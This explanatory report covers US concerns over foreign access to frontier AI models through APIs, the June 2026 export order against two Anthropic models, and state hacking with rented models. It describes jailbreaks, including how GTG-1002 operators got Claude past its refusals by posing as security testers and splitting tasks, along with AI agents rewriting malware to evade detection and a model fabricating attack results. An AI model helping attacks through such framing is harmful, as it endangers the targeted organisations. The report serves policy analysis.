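# Government security concerns about foreign access to frontier AI models over the internet

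## What a foreign user gets from a model run on someone else's servers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, rarely give customers a copy. They run the models on servers and sell access over the internet. Individuals mostly use an app such as ChatGPT, while businesses use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Customers abroad can buy this access in much the same way as domestic customers.

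Since 2024, U.S. officials have discussed whether some foreign use of American AI models is a security problem, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its newest models. Officials fear that a hostile state will use an American model as a tool, for instance to find weaknesses in computer systems, and that a foreign competitor will use the model's answers to build a rival. Critics reply that the United States would lose customers and influence if it restricted access, and other governments have begun to worry about depending on a service that the U.S. government can shut off. Much of this dispute depends on what a foreign customer gets, which is far less than a copy of the model.

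### One request, out and back

When a programmer in Toronto asks a model a question, her software sends a short structured message, along with a secret key that ties the request to her firm's account. The sample message in Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, contains the name of a model (Claude Opus 5.5), the words "Hello, Claude" and a limit of 1,024 tokens on the answer. Tokens are the chunks of text, often short words or parts of words, that models read and write, and developers charge by the token.

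The message travels to a data centre, where chips run the text through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and produce the answer one token at a time. The machines may belong to a cloud company, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models on their platforms. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the computation may by default run in any region where the company has capacity, and a customer who wants it kept in the United States pays 1.1 times the standard price. The programmer in Toronto may therefore get her answer from a machine outside the United States, which would mean that a working set of weights is there too. Unlike someone who owns a copy of the weights, she still has no control over the machine that runs them.

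In Anthropic's sample API exchange, the model answers "Hello, Claude" with "Hello!" The response also includes the model's name, the reason it stopped writing (it had finished) and the token counts used for billing (12 in and 6 out). When a model refuses a request, the response gives the category of policy behind the refusal. The API normally keeps no memory between requests, so in a longer exchange the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. The customer therefore has a full transcript and can store it, study it or feed it to another program.

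Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, and developers charge customers for this reasoning without showing it to them. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning, though customers can request a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same policy and gives a sample bill on which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, or about six hidden tokens for each one in the visible answer.

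Anthropic's API sends customers an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning that they cannot read. The customer's software sends the copy back with the next question, and the server decrypts it so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says it encrypts the reasoning because it does not want others to train their own models on it.

A developer that serves a model through an API does not send users the weights. When Anthropic serves a model this way, the weights "never leave Anthropic's servers", as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein put it (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Unlike the seller of an ordinary product, the developer can therefore end a customer's use at any moment. In June 2026, Anthropic took both of the models in the Commerce Department's order offline for every user in the world within hours. A developer cannot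 do this to a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Weights, rented chips and model access

A government that wants to keep AI capabilities out of foreign hands can regulate the weights, the renting of chips, or the use of a running model. It usually does this through export controls, which require a government licence before a good, a piece of software or a technology goes to a foreign person or place. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most of these controls. They can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the country, the law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the employee's home country.

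Weights are the most obvious target, because anyone who obtains them has the model itself. An adversary could then run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to develop a competing system, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. To prevent this, BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, which the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* dates to 13 January 2025, put the weights of the largest models on the control list along with big clusters of chips. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, roughly double the level of the most advanced models of the day, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing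 the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Even if fully enforced, the Diffusion Rule would not have applied to the programmer in Toronto, because she never receives the weights. It also exempted open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, change and run. These included Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had argued that open weights make AI available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits, and had recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being (NTIA, 2024).

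*Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how developers release their models, notes that published weights need computing infrastructure before anyone can use them. A large model needs a lot of it, and training a new one needs far more. A foreign user can get this computing power through remote compute access, which means renting advanced chips in a distant data centre. American export controls restrict the sale of the best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips by the hour from a cloud provider. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act to address this. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Gottheimer complained that adversaries get around the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce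 Department, but reporting would be voluntary.

Renting chips is easy to confuse with using a model through an API, because both let a foreign customer run instructions on American hardware. But a customer who rents chips decides what to run on them, and can train a model and keep its weights, while an API customer only gets answers from a model that someone else has already trained. A ban on renting chips to Chinese firms would leave them legally free to send questions to Claude or ChatGPT. It also wouldn't stop a firm from downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own chips.

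Model access means using a finished model without having a copy of it. In an example from Just Security, a user in a restricted country asks an American model for the code of a missile guidance system. If the model complies, he gets the code without obtaining weights or chips. Until 2026, export controls hardly touched this kind of use. The June 2026 order to Anthropic treated API access as something that needs a licence, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. A rule on model access still has gaps, because a foreign user whom Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model the same day or, if he has the money and skill, rent chips and train one.

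### Jailbreaks and distillation

Developers restrict the model access they sell by training their models to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters, and forbidding certain uses in their contracts. Two well-known methods let a customer get more out of the service than the developer meant to sell.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give an answer that its safeguards would otherwise block. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past these safeguards more than 70 percent of the time, though the testers were skilled and trying hard, and the rate varied between models. Jailbreaks matter to governments because they let a foreign user go beyond the version of the model that the developer judged fit for the public.

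Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains some of the older one's abilities. Researchers and companies routinely use it for legitimate purposes, often to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They object to distillation at scale without the developer's permission, which US officials call adversarial distillation. The transcripts that every API customer holds can serve as the training data. Distillation also limits what a developer achieves by cutting off a customer. Anthropic can close an account, but a model the customer has already trained has its own weights, runs on machines Anthropic does not control, and may have none of the original's safeguards.

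### The proposal of May 2024

The concern first became a plan for export controls in May 2024. Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024) reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the Biden administration's Commerce Department was considering limits on the export of closed models, whose software and training data the developer keeps secret. At the time, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sell to almost anyone in the world. Researchers in and outside government feared that adversaries would use the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A later version of the story in the Taipei Times (2024) named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the likely targets. It also quoted the Chinese embassy's reply, which referred to "economic coercion and unilateral bullying".

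The plan was at an early stage, and Reuters' sources stressed that a rule was far off. Officials were considering a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. No model then on the market seemed to have reached it, so the rule would have applied only to future ones. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that models were an obvious potential choke point but that it "remains to be seen" whether export controls could work on them in practice. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, told Axios that the government would find it too hard to track where the software was going, and that strict rules on closed models would hurt companies like OpenAI while helping those, like Meta, that gave their models away.

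The plan might not have restricted model access at all. The technology news site The Decoder understood it to cover back-end software but not applications such as ChatGPT. If so, it was closer to a control on weights, and ordinary foreign use would have continued. In September 2024 BIS proposed that developers report on their most powerful models, a step towards knowing which ones to restrict. *Curbing Code*, from the think tank CEPA, observed that the proposal did not distinguish between open and closed models. The control the Biden administration did issue, the Diffusion Rule, applied to weights and did not address customers who send questions to a server.

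### The views in dispute

Those who want tighter control argue that a hostile government can use an American model to work on cyberattacks or weapons without owning it. They also argue that access lets rivals copy the models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory names six Chinese companies that the agencies accuse of doing so. Copiers, they add, get part of the result of frontier research for much less than domestic firms paid for it. Opponents answer that selling widely is itself an advantage, because foreign customers who build on American models have less reason to build on Chinese ones. States that depend on American models also fear that Washington will cut them off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says this fear was confirmed in June 2026, when allied users lost access to two frontier models overnight.

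## The June 2026 order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company considered it too dangerous to sell to the public. It instead gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used the model to find and patch holes in their software. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70, the White House objected. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. In June, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using the model's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

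### The executive order of 2 June

The administration first tried a voluntary approach. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the draft could hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

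Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

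Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order rules this out with a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department already ran export controls. The order has no rule on foreign customers.

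### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, and Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them had found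 a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

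A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The law firm HSF Kramer states the same deadline as fact, but Anthropic did not mention a deadline in its statement that evening.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's explanation the next day in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over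 safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

The partner was Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic later confirmed that a report by Amazon researchers had led to the order. The rest of Amazon's role is less certain. According to press reports, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Unnamed officials also told Politico that, in the talks that followed, they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

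Anthropic agrees that Amazon found a way past the safeguards but says the technique was of little use to an attacker. In its statement of 12 June, the company said the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic added that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence.

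Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

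If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The tests are weaker evidence of whether the same technique would have worked on harder targets, where Fable's greater ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that finding. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders may have trouble checking this with CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the June order.

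It is also unclear whether Amodei refused to fix the problem, as Sacks says, or only refused to take Fable off the market while Anthropic looked into it. Anthropic did not directly address either version, but it wrote that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one fully resistant to jailbreaks. Sacks had written that the problem "should be easily resolved". A fix was not possible in 90 minutes, but by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time.

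### Suspected Chinese access

The day after the order, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter. Such a group could have used the model for hacking or tried to copy it through distillation. This reason fits the order better than the jailbreak alone, because the government banned only foreigners and a jailbreak works just as well for Americans.

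This claim depends on one unnamed source. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear how the White House had learned of the access, which organisation was involved and how it had gained access. The White House and Sacks did not respond to his questions. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. The spokesperson also said that the company prohibits use of its products from within China, though this does not rule out that someone gained access anyway.

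It is also unclear which model the source meant. Albergotti dates the launch of Mythos to April, when Mythos Preview came out, so the suspected access may have happened before Mythos 5 existed. Nolan wrote in Fortune that Semafor had cited several sources and that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but Albergotti's article, as updated on the evening of 13 June, cites a single source for the suspicion and does not connect it to the jailbreak. Anyone with an account could have tried to jailbreak Fable, whereas a group that reached Mythos would have got into a programme open only to selected partners. The natural response to that kind of breach would have been better checks on those partners, and officials would have learned little from it about the risk of selling Fable to the public.

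### The charge of retaliation

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". The company objected to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and was fighting the label in court when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. It had also lobbied against the administration's attempt to override state AI laws.

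Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points to the administration's record of using government power against its opponents, but acknowledges that the action against the models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

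The evidence that the ban was retaliation is circumstantial, consisting of its timing and the administration's past conduct. An administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic. The official said that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That requirement seems to conflict with the executive order, which had described the review as voluntary ten days before the ban. But if the official's account was right, the government could be expected to intervene with another company soon, and it did so two weeks later.

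### The terms on which the models returned

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), a Reuters story based on the department's letter. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that these government-approved partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, which has more safeguards and was built for the public, was still unavailable.

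The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick was not using "alignment" in its usual technical sense of getting a model to do what its developers intend.

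Anthropic's post of 30 June is more specific. Besides the new classifier, which blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, the company made several commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
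- It will quickly notify the government of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research and government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic describes these partly as existing work and partly as new proposals, and does not say which the government demanded. None of them restricts foreign customers. Under the terms Anthropic published, foreign users regained access to Fable in exchange for better safeguards and more government testing, with no requirement to sort users by country.

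Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed score depends on how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale could give officials and developers a common basis for discussing a jailbreak's severity before anyone withdrew a product.

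Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Bove points out that the company had recently filed paperwork for a stock market listing, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn its models off at will. One of its customers, Legion, did sue. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, said its Canadian teams had lost access and its business had suffered.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

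OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, its newest series of models. Instead, on 26 June, the day the government partly released Mythos 5, it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government of their participation. OpenAI said in its announcement that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change on social media with the words "Bad news". OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

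OpenAI and Altman stated these facts publicly, so they are better documented than most of the Anthropic story. The government's reasons are less well documented. HSF Kramer, relying on press reports, says only that officials were evaluating certain security concerns. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

The Commerce Department issued no export control on GPT-5.6, and the limit applied to Americans as well as foreigners. For most customers abroad, the effect was much the same as with Fable, because they could not use the newest model until officials in Washington agreed. The delay lasted 12 days for GPT-5.6, compared with 18 days of export controls on Anthropic.

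The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the limited release that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress later made a similar argument, that every developer now had to read a White House request in light of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI never said it feared an export control, but it had seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, and a request from the same government must have been difficult to refuse.

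### The unpublished review framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the agencies had met their start-of-August deadline for the voluntary framework. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with invited companies. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

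People at the meeting disclosed some details. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that more than ten companies attended and that the framework covered only closed models for the time being. Two people familiar with the meeting said government advisers had told companies that this round of testing would not include open-weight models. The text may not have been final, since participants were still discussing whether to meet again. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House shortly before, asking for its criteria for evaluating models and questioning the basis for the controls on Anthropic.

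For foreign users, much depends on who qualifies as a trusted partner, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond. In mid-October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration had still not published it, he noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication in September. It argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules over open-source developers, who were mostly left out of the preview.

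The administration's second voluntary arrangement was an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire the auditors by the end of the year. The accord is about how companies manage their own models, and none of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe deals with foreign customers.

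### The government's reasoning

The administration's main fear in June seems to have been that a new level of hacking ability would reach people it had not vetted. The NSA's threshold for covered models depends only on cyber capability, Sacks's complaint was about a jailbreak, and the official who spoke to Axios set the limit at the level of Mythos. Nationality probably mattered less than the wording of the order suggests. Export controls are designed to restrict foreigners, so a department that uses them in a hurry will do that whatever the problem is. When officials had more time, as with GPT-5.6, they asked for access to be limited to a small group of approved users instead.

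Nationality did matter for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The first organisations to regain access were all American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. Officials seem to have worried more about foreign access when a model had fewer safeguards.

If the suspicion about China is true, the government was reacting to an adversary that already had access to the model, and the jailbreak was only part of its case. Neither Sacks in his account nor Lutnick in his announcement mentioned such access or cited a case in which a foreign user had harmed anyone with Fable 5 during its three days on the market.

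## The argument that foreign access arms adversaries

The case for restricting foreign access starts from what a hostile intelligence service wants, and does not depend on what anyone did with Fable 5 in June. A service that breaks into a foreign ministry wants the ministry's files, and it doesn't care where the model that helped it was running. If it can rent an American model, it gets most of the practical benefit without stealing weights, smuggling chips or training a model of its own. It also gets each new version as soon as the developer starts selling it.

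Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe the effect on hacking. Work that once took a team of experienced operators can now run continuously, against many targets at once, for fairly unsophisticated people who rent a capable model. For model access to arm an adversary in this way, several things have to be true:

- The model can do work that matters in an attack.
- The adversary can open an account or use someone else's.
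- The safeguards fail often enough for the adversary to get the work done.
- The adversary then does more damage than it could have done with its own hackers and other tools.

There is strong evidence that models can do such work and that hostile users have gotten them to do it. It is much harder to establish how much extra damage those users did as a result.

### Simulated attacks

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported how the best public models had done in a realistic simulation of a cyberattack on a company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more steps than the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, so a thousand would cost about £65,000,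 which is very little for a government.

The NCSC also found that no public model finished the attack and that performance fell sharply in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from the finished product. The models' activity was also fairly easy to detect.

Some of these limits did not last long. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as a test. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on another test that no model had solved before. But both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside.

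AISI also tracks the length of the longest tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest result, from a harder test on a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to a successful attack. The two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that the government had held back in June, failed every time. The NCSC wrote in December that the progress of frontier models ["changes the risk calculus for all organisations"].

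The security testing firm Irregular reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The firm judged that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see the model succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 percent for evading detection, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor.

### Imperfect safeguards

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the result shows what an attacker could do after getting past all of them. An ordinary customer would meet refusals first. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a user who keeps trying risks exposure, but an intelligence service can make many attempts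 from many accounts.

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's scale of cyber capability, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. For those who want tighter control, the main problem is that a very dangerous ability is on general sale, and only safeguards that sometimes fail keep a hostile customer from using it.

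### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The best-documented case of a state using a rented model for hacking predates all of these models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group was using Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software by itself. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

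People chose the targets. Claude then explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and ran attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in mainly to approve important moves, such as going from exploring a network to attacking it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

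Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around its training by claiming to be security professionals testing their clients' defences, and by giving it small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Despite the campaign's scale, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

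The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company determined the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and brought in the authorities. Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had been running. There was evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted, and closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network.

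The GTG-1002 case shows that a state-backed group could get useful work out of an American model whose maker bans use from China. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the labour, but that figure does not measure how much less the group could have done without it. The group relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools that human operators can also run. Lohn (2026) reminded a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese hackers were stealing from American defence contractors more than twenty years ago. GTG-1002 most likely saved staff time by using Claude, which would have let it attack more organisations at once.

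### State-linked cases in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported further cases, including one involving a Russian-speaking group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

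This group used AI at every stage. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer did. Defenders have long relied on detection to slow attackers down, because attackers have to build new tools once their old ones are exposed. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", a capable group could now replace its tools faster than defenders can learn to spot them.

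A second group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. They had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of these searches turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says some of the material the group collected fits the priorities of state intelligence, but does not say the students worked for the state. The group looked for targets around the world but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China.

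Other cases in the September report had links to Iran and Yemen, and the misuse went beyond hacking to state surveillance and software for weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In October, OpenAI reported Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. Such campaigns are weaker evidence for restricting the newest models in particular, since a much less capable model can write passable propaganda.

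The same is partly true of the hacking cases. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its two most capable models, between December 2025 and August 2026. Every hacking case involved its weaker models, so an order like the one in June, which covered only Fable and Mythos, would have prevented none of them. Advocates of control can answer that if spies got this much from weaker models, they would get more from stronger ones. Fable had also been on sale for only a short part of that period, and its heavier safeguards may explain why Anthropic found nothing.

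### Watching the adversary

One reply to the argument is that adversaries pose the least risk when they use a hosted model. The developer sees every request that reaches its servers, which let Anthropic reconstruct GTG-1002's work in detail. Anthropic could also cut off the group's access to Claude and warn the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no outsider would have seen its requests.

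Monitoring also improves the safeguards. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most had used Claude to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware, and only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 posed a higher average risk than the rest, and Anthropic has adjusted its classifiers to detect the behaviour of high-risk users. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially dangerous.

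Foreign access also has an intelligence benefit for a government. Foreign spies who use Claude reveal their targets and methods to an American company that shares what it learns with the authorities. If the company shuts out all foreigners, these spies may switch to a model that no American can monitor, such as one of the open-weight models with similar abilities.

Those who favour restrictions answer that monitoring often detects misuse too late. GTG-1002 had broken into several organisations before Anthropic closed its accounts, and the Changsha group kept the attack code it had developed with Claude's help. Nobody knows how many groups the developers have missed. Each developer also sees only the activity on its own service, so a group that divides its work between Claude and ChatGPT shows each company only part of the operation.

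Stolen API keys make detection harder still, because a request sent with another customer's key looks as if it came from that customer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks. But stolen keys would also defeat a ban on foreign customers, because a spy's requests sent with an American company's key would appear to come from that company.

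The monitoring argument is therefore a good reason to prefer hosted models to published weights. It is a weaker reason to let hostile states use hosted models, unless they would otherwise use something nearly as good that nobody can monitor.

### Defenders with the same models

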